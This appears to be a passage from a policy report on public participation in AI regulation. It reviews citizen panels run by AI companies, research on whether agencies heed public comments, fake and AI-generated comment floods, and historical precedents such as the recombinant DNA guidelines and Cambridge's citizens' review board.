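A representative panel is a group chosen by lot or sampling to mirror the population. Its members learn about the issue, discuss it and make recommendations. Unlike open comment, a panel doesn't depend on people hearing about a proposal and finding time to write. AI companies have tried several versions, some of which were closer to opinion polls.

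The best-known is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public input into technology. In this vote, mentioned earlier, about 1,000 American adults used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own, to say what principles an AI model should follow. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and irrelevant statements, kept statements with broad support among people who otherwise disagreed, and rewrote them as a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model.

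The public's list overlapped with Anthropic's constitution by about half. It put more weight on impartiality and on making the model accessible to people with disabilities. Anthropic trained one small model on each. The two performed about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the model trained on the public's list showed less bias across nine social categories. Both models were experimental, but in 2024 Anthropic took a principle about disability rights from the exercise and added it to the constitution of Claude 3, a commercial product.

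This is unusually good evidence that public input changed a model, although the change was a single principle. The participants voted online without being briefed or deliberating together, so they weren't a panel in the full sense. Anthropic also chose the question, which was about how a model should behave, not whether to release it or how much risk would be acceptable.

Also in 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to experiment with "democratic inputs" to AI. The teams used different samples and methods, including video discussions and software for finding points of agreement. One team developed guidelines for how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information and wars. It recruited Americans for online dialogues, used GPT-4 to turn their points of agreement into draft guidelines, and revised the drafts with experts and the public before a final vote. The team reported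 that such a process could involve more than 1,500 people, take two weeks and cost around $10,000. Between 75% and 81% of participants supported the guidelines.

OpenAI had said at the start that the results would not bind it. It responded mainly by setting up a team to develop ways of using public input. In 2025 that team asked more than 1,000 people in various countries to rank possible answers to sensitive questions, then compared their preferences with the Model Spec, OpenAI's document describing how its models should behave. People mostly agreed with the document. OpenAI changed some passages where they didn't and left others unchanged.

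Meta came closer to a true panel in 2023, when it worked with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. They recruited 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to consider questions such as how human-like a chatbot should be. Participants read briefing materials, talked in small groups, questioned experts, and answered the same survey before and after. This method shows what people think after learning about a subject, which is probably what a regulator would want to know. Meta said it would use the results in its work, but it's difficult to trace a particular product change to them.

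An agency could give a panel more influence than these companies did by convening it while writing a standard. Members could hear from weapons experts, developers and patients, then say how much uplift they would accept in return for better medical research. The agency would put their recommendation in the docket and have to explain any departure from it. The OpenAI-funded experiment suggests that the cost and time would be manageable, although weapons risks would need much more explanation than medical advice.

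Panels are better than open comment for deciding how much risk is tolerable, but they can't replace it for finding facts the agency has missed, because a random sample will miss most people with unusual knowledge. A group that makes up one in 500 of the population would have about two members in a sample of 1,000, and perhaps none in a panel small enough to meet in one room. A method that keeps only widely supported statements may also discard what those two people say.

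### Harms that a general standard would miss

The main objection to taking public comment only on standards is that some harms are specific to one model or one place. The chance to comment on a general standard would come long before people knew about the system that would affect them. A tenant in Cleveland has good reason to object when a landlord starts using a particular model to screen applicants, but is unlikely to have read an earlier federal draft on language-model testing.

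The existing proposals give this objection some force. Anthropic's framework covers four catastrophic risks. Khan notes that OpenAI's definition of safety similarly leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and lost jobs. The first draft of AI 800-1 expressly excluded bias and discrimination. A model could pass every test in such a standard and still treat tenants unfairly.

In March 2026 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and 17 other groups commented on NIST's draft guide to benchmarks, the standardised tests that evaluators use to compare models. EPIC (2026) reports that they asked for civil rights to be an explicit requirement and for separate benchmarks in areas such as housing and lending. This supports the middle position, because a tenants' organisation can comment once on a housing or lending test, and evaluators can then use that test on every model.

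Some companies have their own reasons to want tests for particular uses. The AI Alliance pointed out to NIST that summarising a restaurant's lunch options carries a different risk from summarising a terrorist organisation's threats, even though the technical task is the same. It used the example to argue that developers shouldn't bear all the responsibility. The example also implies that businesses using a model should have to test it for their own purposes.

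ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft NIST method that organisations can use to build their own tests instead of relying on one test for everybody. A hospital could use it to check how a model transcribes the accents of its own patients. NIST can't make the hospital use the method, and the method doesn't guarantee that the hospital will ask those patients what to test for, but a binding standard could require both.

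But the objection seems right for public agencies. A general standard for benefits software might have required Arkansas to test its home-care algorithm, but probably not to check how the system recorded an amputee's feet. An agency using such software should have to consult the people affected about the particular system, even if it also follows a national standard.

Dangers that first appear in a new frontier model are harder to deal with, since neither the developer nor the commenters are likely to have foreseen them. Existing tests may also miss them. The U.S. AI Safety Institute acknowledged in its second draft that a model's performance on one task may be a poor predictor of its performance on another.

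Publishing each model's results would help, because outside researchers could notice that the tests had missed something. Section 553 also gives people the right to petition an agency to change a rule. A hospital that found a model giving dangerous advice about a rare disease could petition for a new test with that evidence. But an agency may take years to act on a petition, and by then the developer will probably have replaced the model.

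Evaluators would therefore need some power to act on dangers that the standard doesn't mention. This would weaken the bargain, since they could then delay a model for reasons nobody had been able to comment on. Anthropic's option of limiting the agency to listed violations would prevent this, but the agency might then be unable to respond to a new danger unless an evaluator classed it under one of the four risks. A compromise would be to let evaluators impose a short delay for an unlisted danger if they published as much of their reasoning as security allowed and the agency then took comments on whether to add the danger to the standard.

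## Who comments and who is heeded

Any proposal to take public comment on AI, whether on each model or only on standards, assumes that comments influence decisions. Political scientists have tested that assumption on American rulemaking for decades. Most now agree that comments sometimes change rules, but they disagree about how often, and about whether businesses win more changes than other commenters.

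### What the studies found

The best-known result comes from *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006), which analysed more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. The study examined whether commenters wanted more or less regulation than the agency had proposed, and which way the agency then moved. Business commenters had an important influence on the final rules, and other commenters did not. Businesses had more influence when they submitted a larger share of the comments.

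In *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations* (2006), Susan Webb Yackee reported on 40 rules and 1,444 comments from interest groups, and found that the groups had less influence when Congress was paying attention. This is mildly encouraging for AI, since Congress is unlikely to ignore a decision about a leading model.

Libgober and Rashin (2023), in *What Public Comments During Rulemaking Do (and Why)*, asked whether comments persuade officials by giving them information or by threatening to involve the courts or Congress. They read 300 comments from firms and interest groups on 30 rules from six financial regulators. About 80% of the comments were purely informational. Threats were rare, and rich organisations made them no more often than poor ones. This is some evidence against the view that comments work mainly through fear of a lawsuit, although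 a good objection can provide grounds for a lawsuit without mentioning one.

Agencies can also answer a comment without acting on it. In *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026), Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it made no corresponding change to the binding text. According to a summary in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), agencies often cited comments that they went on to reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love thinks agencies do this to build a record that will stand up in court while keeping control of the policy.

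Shapiro found something similar in *When Will They Listen?*, a study of rules with large economic effects. Agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised, including more than half of the requests for clearer wording but a much smaller share of the requests for a different policy. Objections to a rule's legal basis got the most detailed replies but rarely led to a change. A duty to answer comments on AI might likewise produce long answers and few changes, although a third of Love's citations did come with a change.

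The largest collection of comments gives somewhat more encouraging results. Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKET*, gathered 42.3 million comments sent to 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026, and used language models to match them to provisions of rules. They could link only about 18% of comments to an agency's response. Agencies adopted the wording of 11% of comments matched to provisions they had modified, and 26% of those matched to provisions they had newly added. Both rates leave out provisions that agencies kept unchanged, so the rate across all comments would be lower.

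None of this shows that agencies heed the people a rule affects most. Judge-Lord's *The Environmental Justice Movement and Bureaucratic Policymaking* found, in a random sample of 182 rulemakings, that community groups from heavily polluted places and tribal governments were among the organisations least likely to get the policy changes they asked for. These groups are about the closest equivalent in American rulemaking to the "affected communities" that advocates of comment on AI have in mind.

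### Why a change after a comment proves little

Rules change a great deal between proposal and final version, whether or not anyone comments. Leahey, in *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*, argues that researchers should count individual commands instead of whole rules, and by that count most proposed commands don't appear in the final rule. Officials reconsider, the White House reviews the draft, a court decides a related case, or a new president takes office. An agency may even propose something stricter than it wants so that it has room to compromise later. When an agency makes a change that a commenter asked for, any of these could be the reason.

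*Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) follows individual obligations, such as a deadline or a reporting duty. It covers 36 rulemakings by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) from 2010 to 2022, with 70,075 usable comments. A language model identified the obligations in each proposed and final rule and decided which comments addressed which obligation. Fan and Yao checked samples of its work by hand. The model found 12,243 proposed obligations in 29 of the rulemakings, and commenters had addressed fewer than 6% of these obligations.

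The EPA revised 69% of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed and 51.5% of the others. Comments may not have caused this difference, because people may comment more on rules that the EPA is going to rewrite anyway. The link between comments and revision was much less certain when Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rulemaking. The odds of revision were 1.54 times as high for the heavily discussed obligations, with a plausible range from 0.83 to 2.87, where 1 would mean no difference. Most of the revised obligations had drawn no comments.

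Whether commenters supported or opposed an obligation also made little difference to whether the EPA revised it. The agency revised 62% of the obligations with at least one opponent and 68% of those with at least one supporter. Some obligations had both, so the comparison is rough, but the pattern would probably have been clearer if the EPA had treated comments as votes.

Fan and Yao's result on organisations seems to contradict the older finding of business influence. They looked at heavily discussed obligations that the EPA had changed. Most of the changes were substantive regardless of who commented, but purely editorial changes were more common where most commenters were organisations (13 of 70 changes) than elsewhere (2 of 45). This result deserves little weight because Fan and Yao had to guess from a comment's title whether an organisation had sent it, and a stricter method of guessing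 left too few cases to compare.

 

Fan and Yao also found that software can mistake substantive changes for editing, which is a problem for all research of this kind. The software had classed 58 changes as editing because the wording had barely changed. When Fan and Yao read the same obligations and asked whether a company would have to behave differently, they left only 15 in that class.

They conclude that the main inequality arises before the agency responds, because some people have more time and skill than others to find the obligation that matters and contest it. Their data fit that conclusion but don't rule out that agencies also favour some commenters over others.

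Evidence of influence is stronger when it is hard to explain any other way. In *DOCKET*, agencies adopted a comment's wording 74% of the time when they said they agreed with it, and less than 3% when they said they disagreed. NIST's new section on cloud companies and app stores is also persuasive evidence because it answered a specific complaint about the first draft.

### Lobbying outside the docket

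Companies can talk to officials before the comment period opens, while the agency is still deciding what to propose and changes are easiest to make. In *Rulemaking in the Shade*, Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011) studied this stage for the EPA's limits on toxic air pollution and found that industry had roughly 170 times as many informal contacts with the agency as public interest groups did.

Lobbyists get another chance to influence a rule when the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the White House, reviews it. The Center for Progressive Reform, which favours stronger regulation, describes a study of these reviews by Haeder and Yackee. The study found that more lobbying was associated with more substantial changes, and that the process tended to favour businesses, which usually wanted weaker protections.

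A company that gets what it wants in the proposal has no need to change it afterwards. Researchers who compare the proposal with the final rule would miss this influence, so their studies may well understate how much businesses shape rules.

Private contact before the comment period matters more for frontier models than for most rules. Under the June order, a developer and the government can discuss a model in confidence for weeks before even the trusted partners get it. If a comment period opened after that, the public would be commenting on matters the two sides had largely settled. A legislature could reduce the problem by requiring officials to record their earlier contacts with the developer in the docket.

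### Three ways to capture a comment process

The simplest way to dominate a comment process is to spend more on it. A large company can pay people to watch for notices and write long replies, while a tenant has to do this after work. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research that found a huge gap between individuals, who tended to send mass comments with little new information, and organised interests, which sent enormous comments that seemed intended for "packing the record" before a lawsuit.

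The gap also appears in AI policy. Tran and colleagues collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. They set aside 10,452 as too short to contain much substance, about four-fifths of them from individuals. Businesses submitted more of the remaining 2,664 comments than any other group.

Technical language can exclude people even when they have time to write. Spangher and colleagues found that 63% of industry's comments were mainly about costs and 67% of law firms' were mainly about legal authority. Agencies have to address both subjects, so they can easily use such comments. Individuals wrote about subjects ranging from pollution to fairness. An official can check an estimate that a rule will cost $40 million, but may not know how to use a letter explaining that an automated interview was humiliating.

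A regulator may also depend on the company for its facts. Legal scholars call it "information capture" when well-resourced participants gain an advantage by submitting large volumes of technical material. Tran and colleagues looked for signs of this in AI policy and found few. Comments from universities, governments, trade associations and civil society groups cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as business comments of the same length. University commenters cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did.

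That is good evidence that AI companies aren't overwhelming regulators with citations, but it doesn't show that regulators can do without the companies' input. A developer that has tested an unreleased model has the most relevant evidence but nothing public to cite, while a professor may cite many papers about older models. Businesses also relied on weaker sources when they cited their own research. Preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed, made up 64% of those citations, compared with 38% for universities.

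For frontier AI, the worst of these problems is that outsiders depend on the developer for information. Money can pay for advocates, and experts can explain technical language, but neither helps outsiders see test results the developer kept private. Outsiders can measure air pollution themselves, but before a model's release, perhaps only the developer, some government evaluators and a few chosen partners have used it. If the developer writes that its safeguards stop nearly all attacks, most commenters can express doubt but can't test the claim.

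Outsiders can comment more easily on standards than on an unreleased model, because they can draw on experience with models that are already public. Commenting on a specific model also becomes easier after release, when researchers can test it themselves. A comment period before release would therefore need independent test results in the docket from the start. Without them, the developer would have an advantage over every other commenter, however fairly officials read the comments.

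### Volume and fraud

Very large dockets get a lot of press, but Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, write that federal proposals rarely attract 100,000 comments. Both used to answer public comments as federal officials. They point out that the law doesn't require agencies to consider how many comments they receive, and that a huge total can hide the few comments with information an agency could use.

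Organised campaigns produce most of the very large comment totals, and they seem to achieve little. *Lost in the Flood?* (2019) covers more than 1,000 campaigns aimed at EPA rules between 2012 and 2016. The agency gave them a limited procedural response but not a substantive one. Most were fairly small, with a median of 408 submissions according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Are Agencies Responsive To Mass Comment Campaigns?*, although a few very large ones raised the average to 10,487. In *Policy Influence*, Judge-Lord also found little evidence that public pressure made lobbying more successful.

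In *Rulemaking, Democracy, and Torrents of E-Mail*, Nina Mendelson argues that agencies should take comments from mass email campaigns more seriously, as expressions of what the public wants. Her argument has some force for AI, where decisions depend heavily on how much risk people will accept. But people who answer a campaign email are not a cross-section of the public, and a representative panel would measure opinion better.

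The number of comments may also be inflated by fakes. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received more than 22 million comments on repealing its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. The New York Attorney General investigated and concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press.

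Both sides of the net neutrality debate produced fake comments. A broadband industry group spent $4.2 million on a campaign that generated more than 8.5 million of them, according to The Republic's *NY AG*. The industry had hired marketing firms to sign up supporters with gift cards and sweepstakes, but CircleID (2021) quotes the Attorney General's finding that nearly all of these firms made up the responses. One comment bore the name of a New York man who had died seven years earlier. The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality* reports that one college student in California apparently submitted about 7.7 million comments for the other side.

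Law Street Media's *New York AG Investigation Report Finding 18 Million Fake Comments* reports $4.4 million in resulting penalties and repayments and names three marketing companies. According to Law&Crime, the Attorney General did not find that the broadband companies had broken New York law, though their conduct raised "serious concerns".

The fake comments probably didn't decide the outcome, since the FCC had already proposed the repeal and had no duty to tally comments for and against. But they made it nearly impossible to tell what the public thought, and they attributed to millions of real people statements those people hadn't made.

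Until September 2026, anyone could inflate the comment count on Regulations.gov, the government's main website for comments, without writing fake comments. The site asked people who attached a file how many others it represented, and added whatever number they typed, up to 999,999, to the public count. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) describe testing this on one docket, where the count jumped from 310 to over a million. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposal about federal grants when the true figure was about 164,000. The agency that runs the site removed the question on 4 September.

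### Comments written by AI

The fake comments from 2017 were easy to spot because they were crude. The security expert Schneier (2021) warned that people could use AI to write enormous numbers of convincing comments and drown out real ones. A model can give each comment its own wording, tone and invented life story at almost no cost.

The evidence from 2026 is suggestive but doesn't establish how often this happens. *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026), a news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists, describes officials in several places as "inundated with seemingly fake public feedback" against renewable energy. AI may have written the comments, but the 2017 case shows that a campaign can produce fake comments without it.

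AI has more clearly increased the number of genuine submissions. Complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which handles complaints about banks and lenders, had risen fivefold by September 2026. *Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold* (Chen, 2026) attributes the rise to ordinary people using AI to file, not to bad actors. Complaints aren't comments on rules, but they take similar effort to write. An agency that asked the public about a popular AI model could receive a million sincere comments, all worded differently, and have to find the significant ones before the model was out of date.

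### Possible remedies

Identity checks are the obvious response to fraud. They would have caught the student's comments if he invented the names, but the marketing firms used real people's details, so agencies would have had to ask those people to confirm that they had sent the comments. Checks also discourage some of the most useful commenters, such as an employee of an AI company who knows that a safety test went badly.

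How much a commenter's identity matters depends on what the comment is for. If someone points out a real flaw in a test, the agency should fix the flaw even if the name is false. Identity matters more when the comment describes personal experience or claims to show public support. An agency could therefore accept anonymous technical objections and ask for confirmation only from people who say a system harmed them.

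Agencies can also group duplicates, so that officials read one copy of a form letter instead of 50,000. Grouping seems to lose little information. About a third of the comments that Fan and Yao matched to an obligation were near-identical form letters, and counting each letter once did not weaken their main result. But software that compares wording will miss letters that AI has rewritten, so agencies would have to group comments by argument.

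Software can now match comments to agency replies, though imperfectly. Spangher and colleagues tested their system on the FCC docket, where it found 88% of the roughly 1,200 links between comments and replies that another researcher had already traced. The missed 12% should concern any official who relies on such a system, particularly because unusual objections are the easiest to misfile. At least seven federal agencies already report using AI to help analyse comments. In SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), former officials warn that courts may overturn actions that agencies take with AI's help.

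Structured questions would help people who don't know where to start. An agency could ask nurses whether a transcription tool gets drug names right, instead of inviting views on a 200-page document. Commenters addressed fewer than 6% of the obligations in Fan and Yao's sample, and such questions could raise that share. But the agency might ask only about what it wants to hear, so it would need to leave space for other objections.

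In a related proposal published by the Federation of American Scientists, agencies would seek different kinds of input at different stages. They might ask the public about goals early on and specialists about methods later. With both the proposed and final rules, the agency would publish a statement of what this input had changed, which a court could consider. This would make it harder for agencies to present an acknowledgement of comments as a response to them, but the proposal has no results yet.

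As Caputo suggests, AI could help lay people write better comments, but findings by Spangher and colleagues suggest caution about how it is used. They had five models, none newer than GPT-5, write comments on 558 sets of proposed rules and compared these with people's comments. Only 18–30% of the models' points matched one made by a person. On points that both addressed, the comments from most models agreed most often with those from government or industry and least often with those from labour unions. The gap was large for some older models but fairly small for GPT-5, whose comments agreed with industry 68% of the time and with unions 61%.

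The models' comments were also too polite. About 30% of people's claims opposed a proposal outright, compared with 5% of GPT-5 mini's. Arguments from personal experience made up only 6% of the human total and less than 1% of the AI total. Telling a model to write as a union member or an affected individual didn't solve the problem.

However, these models were writing from scratch, without a person's own facts. A tool that first asked a home-care patient what had happened, then helped organize the account, might do much better. It would be sensible to test such a tool before an agency relied on it. A developer's chatbot would also be a poor choice for helping people object to that developer's next model.

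Paying for public advocates would address more of the underlying inequality. An advocate could follow dockets full-time on behalf of tenants or patients and turn their complaints into objections an agency can act on. Some indirect evidence suggests this would work. Maraam Dwidar, a political scientist, told the Niskanen Center that agencies do change rules in response to interest groups, especially coalitions whose members represent different kinds of people. In Tran and colleagues' sample, civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did in comments of equal length, so they can apparently compete on evidence when they have the staff.

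An advocate could also get confidential access to a developer's test results, which the public can't have. Nobody has tried this for a frontier model, and the advocate would have to keep secrets from the people they represented. But it is the only one of these remedies that would make the regulator less dependent on the developer for facts.

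## Whether public input improved earlier technology decisions

Comments can change a decision without making it better. "Better" could mean that the result was safer, that the authority reasoned more carefully, that more people accepted the outcome, or that nobody had to reverse it later. These don't always go together. A town may welcome a dangerous plant for the tax revenue, and opponents may fight a carefully reasoned approval in court for years. Safety matters most for frontier models, but it is the hardest to measure because nobody can count the accidents a decision prevented.

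### Two reviews of environmental decisions

Most of the systematic evidence concerns environmental decisions. *Evaluating Dispute Resolution as an Approach to Public Participation* (Beierle and Cayford, 2001) describes an analysis of 239 case studies, selected from more than 1,800 because they had enough detail. All the cases were American and dated from 1970 or later. Researchers coded each one for more than 100 attributes and rated how far it had achieved five goals.

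Among cases with usable evidence, 77% scored high for educating the participants, 68% for improving the quality of the decision, 61% for resolving conflict and 58% for bringing public values into the decision, but only 45% for building trust in the agency. Beierle and Cayford judged quality by contributions such as supplying missing information, catching a mistake or proposing a better alternative. The quality score doesn't measure later environmental results, such as cleaner water. The scores also depend on what the original writers chose to report. The sample leaned somewhat towards successes, though Beierle and Cayford found that this didn't change their main conclusions.

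The scores cover only the people who took part. In about a quarter of cases, the participants resembled the wider public in traits such as income and education. Fewer than half the cases included everyone with an interest in the decision.

Results varied greatly with the form of participation. In the pair's 2002 book, more than 90% of negotiations and mediations were rated highly successful, compared with less than a quarter of processes built around public meetings and hearings. A written comment period is more like the meetings, since people submit their views and the agency alone makes the decision. It also requires the agency to respond to comments, but these ratings can't show how much that helps.

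Negotiators sometimes reached agreement by leaving out people or issues. Beierle and Cayford looked at 73 cases in which a consensus-seeking group had resolved a conflict. In 36% of them, excluding someone, losing a dissenter or avoiding an issue had made agreement possible, or at least easier. The EPA, for example, brought businesses, environmentalists and public interest groups together to write rules on cleaner petrol. Their agreement was arguably cheaper and more satisfying to all of them than what the usual process would have produced. But nobody had consulted drivers, who would pay for it, and they were furious at a hearing in Milwaukee. Developers, evaluators and a few advocacy groups could make the same mistake when negotiating an AI standard.

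In 2008 a panel of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed this study and many others in the National Academies' *The Effects of Public Participation*. It concluded that more participation is associated with better decisions on average, but can also lead to worse outcomes than less participation would. The panel found few controlled experiments and warned that researchers who favour participation may be more likely to study it.

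One of those experiments shows that people can be more willing to accept the same decision if they think the public helped make it. Arvai (2003) gave 378 people the same information about NASA's decision to use a nuclear generator in space. Some read that experts had planned the mission, and others read that the public had played an equal part. The second group supported the decision more, although both groups ranked the risks about the same.

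The panel also describes a comparison of six ordinary EPA rulemakings with eight in which interested groups had negotiated the rule. The 152 participants rated the negotiated rules better on 13 of 15 criteria, including the quality of the scientific analysis, but lawsuits followed both kinds of rule equally often. The study does not compare rules made with and without public comment, because ordinary rulemaking already includes it.

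Research on estuaries shows a similar gap between what participants said and what they did. People in 20 estuaries with a participatory planning programme reported more trust and more effective policies than people in 10 estuaries without one, but they scored lower on a measure of actual cooperation. The programme may have taken on harder problems, or it may have produced agreements that were mostly not put into practice.

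The panel found little support for critics' common fear that officials will please the public at the expense of good science. In Beierle and Cayford's data, cases that did well on one goal tended to do well on the others, with a median correlation of 0.46. Part of that correlation may be a halo effect, in which people who liked the process also thought well of the decision.

The benefits of public input depended on how much time people had and whether they could influence decisions. At sites where the Department of Energy was cleaning up after nuclear weapons production, the most successful advisory boards met for two days every other month and had standing committees. Boards that had the same committees but met for three or four hours a month were only moderately successful. The panel also thought token consultation was counterproductive. Agencies need a "commitment to use the process to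 inform their actions", according to a passage quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Public Participation in Environmental Decisionmaking*. A developer that opened a comment period after setting its launch date would have trouble showing that commitment.

Most of these cases concerned rivers, forests and waste sites, where people could see what was at stake. Disputes over new technologies are closer to AI, but they are weaker evidence. When no accident follows a decision, it is impossible to know how much credit the public deserves, because nobody can rerun the decision without public input. The best-known disputes are also a poor sample because people remember them for the conflict. Many quieter comment periods have been forgotten, including some in which a letter fixed a mistake and others in which nobody said anything useful.

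### The national rules on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. They often put the result, called recombinant DNA, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Some worried about creating a new disease. In 1974 a group of leading researchers asked their colleagues to postpone the experiments that seemed most dangerous. In February 1975, about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed to resume most of the work with safeguards.

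The people at the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA were scientists, apart from a few lawyers and reporters. Science for the People, a left-wing scientists' group, sent an open letter arguing that the public should take part in decisions about this research. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recalls that the conference never formally discussed the letter.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded most of the research and had to turn the Asilomar agreement into detailed guidelines. Its new director, Donald Fredrickson, held a public hearing in February 1976, although the law didn't require one and the committee that had drafted the guidelines was dismayed. Fredrickson writes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that NIH made some changes afterwards, mainly to add administrative structure. It also changed some "shoulds" to "shalls".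 The final version, issued that June, was stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, but the hearing changed so little that the scientists on the committee were probably responsible for most of the added strictness.

NIH issued the guidelines before preparing an environmental impact statement. Fredrickson thought the statement could take years, and scientists were losing patience with the voluntary restrictions. NIH published a draft of the statement in September 1976 and the final version in October 1977, sixteen months after the guidelines. By then opponents had filed two lawsuits, one to stop all recombinant DNA research and another to block an experiment designed to measure the risks. Blocking the experiment would have left everyone knowing less about the danger. The judge in that case refused to stop it, finding that NIH had taken a "hard look" at the consequences.

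Within six months of issuing the guidelines, NIH saw that they needed revision. Its committee published a proposal in September 1977, and a two-day hearing followed in December. NIH published a further version in July 1978, received 170 letters and took part in another hearing. The revision took effect in January 1979, thirty months after the original guidelines were issued. During that time the rules stayed practically unchanged while the science advanced. Fredrickson attributes only a few weeks of the delay to the final round of public review, and thinks that because of it even the fiercest critics could not complain that they hadn't been consulted.

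The revised guidelines exempted many experiments that scientists now considered harmless and made the process more open. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), NIH had to publish any proposed change at least thirty days before the committee met, and the committee discussed the comments in public. Fourteen new members joined the committee, six of them non-biologists. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* reports that Fredrickson at first doubted whether lay members could follow the science but later decided that they had eased the political tension.

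His main regret was that the molecular biologists hadn't consulted enough specialists in infectious disease, who knew how unlikely it was that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* would cause an epidemic. A wider call for comments in 1975 might have reached those specialists and made much of the later revision unnecessary. In this case better information would have led to looser rules, so advocates would be wrong to assume that public input always makes a technology safer by restricting it.

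Recombinant DNA research produced no new epidemic germ over the next three decades. That is reassuring about the technology, but it is little evidence that the guidelines prevented harm, since the experiments may never have been as dangerous as people feared.

### A citizens' board in Cambridge

Harvard's first public notice of its plans for recombinant DNA research did not mention recombinant DNA. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, reports that it ran among the classified advertisements in a local newspaper in February 1976. It announced a meeting about a grant to "renovate" laboratory space for research on "animal cells, tumors, viruses, and plasmids". Few people came. The mayor of Cambridge, Alfred Vellucci, learned about the laboratory in June from a cover story in the *Boston Phoenix*.

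Harvard was planning a laboratory with P3 physical containment, the second-highest of four levels, and some of its biologists objected. Vellucci, who had often picked fights with the university, called hearings and asked whether such work belonged in one of the most densely populated cities in the country. In July the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments requiring P3 or P4 containment, according to Science for the People's *Recombinant DNA Research*.

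The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a review board. He chose residents, among them a structural engineer, a nurse, a former mayor, a nun from a local hospital and a doctor who specialised in infectious disease. In a letter for the City of Cambridge (1976), Sullivan explained why he had rejected two obvious alternatives, a board of advocates from both sides with a few neutral members and a board of scientists. He expected that the advocates would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members, and that he would struggle to find scientists who hadn't already taken a position.

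The board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. In January 1977 it unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead under slightly stricter conditions than NIH's. The council passed the resulting ordinance 9–0 in February, about seven months after the moratorium began.

The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) banned P4 experiments and required P3 laboratories to use specially weakened organisms. Laboratories had to train their staff, monitor workers for escaped bacteria and report unusual illnesses. Each institution's safety committee had to include a technician and a member of the community. A new city committee would review proposals and inspect laboratories, and the city could fine violators $200 a day or close them down. The ordinance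 applied to every laboratory in Cambridge, whereas NIH could enforce its guidelines only on research it funded. It therefore filled a gap similar to the one that now exists for private AI developers.

Prominent scientists on both sides praised the board. Dalton's *DNA, Eventually* quotes George Wald, who opposed the research but called the board's judgement "sober". Matthew Meselson, who supported the research, had only one reservation, that the rule on weakened organisms was strict enough for P4 work. The board had borrowed that rule from a University of Michigan study and other conditions from similar reports. Its members listened to experts who disagreed and chose among their proposals. They satisfied people who had been fighting for months, but didn't discover a danger that the experts had missed.

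One drawback was that the moratorium could delay experiments at MIT, which already had a P3 laboratory. Harvard's new laboratory wouldn't be ready until May or June 1977 anyway. The Nobel laureate David Baltimore complained that the ordinance forbade work at MIT that NIH allowed.

Residents made a more concrete contribution to safety in 1980, when the biotechnology company Biogen wanted to open a laboratory in the city. The reconvened board found that many buildings near the site had wooden sewer pipes more than a century old, known for leaking into basements. A molecular biologist in Geneva, where Biogen was based, would have had little reason to ask about the pipes. Biogen confirmed that it would sterilise its waste before putting it down the drain.

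Even so, in June 1982 a Biogen technician poured five gallons of engineered *E. coli* down a sink. The company said the bacteria weren't dangerous, but its president still had to answer questions from city officials and take samples from the sewers. The council had accidentally repealed the ordinance in 1978, and by the following year the oversight committee had lost too many members to function. Nobody appears to have fixed either problem until Biogen arrived.

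Biogen accepted health monitoring, inspections and fees. It objected mainly to renewing its permit every year, because it was about to spend millions of dollars on a site that the city could then shut down. The city agreed to an annual inspection instead. Biogen would accept strict rules as long as they were stable, which suggests that AI companies might object less to demanding standards than to asking permission for each release.

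The process may also have helped the local industry. Biogen wrote in internal documents that in Cambridge "the battle [...] has been fought", while nearby towns remained uncertain. Biogen's lawyer told The Harvard Crimson (1980) that dealing with the city offered "a degree of predictability". In GBH News' *Fifty years later Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026), Phillip Sharp, a Nobel laureate who co-founded Biogen, still credited the hearings.

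Neighbouring cities provide a rough comparison. Another company, the Genetics Institute, first tried to open in Somerville, which had never debated the subject and had no ordinance. About 200 residents came to question the plan, and the city wouldn't issue a permit. The company then met more opposition in Boston before moving in 1982 to Cambridge, where no residents came to oppose Biogen's expansion that year.

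But both companies also wanted to be near Harvard and MIT. The promise of jobs and tax revenue had won over Vellucci himself. California's biotechnology industry grew quickly too, with companies such as Genentech choosing towns that left them alone. The Cambridge hearings probably made the research easier to accept, but the industry could grow without them.

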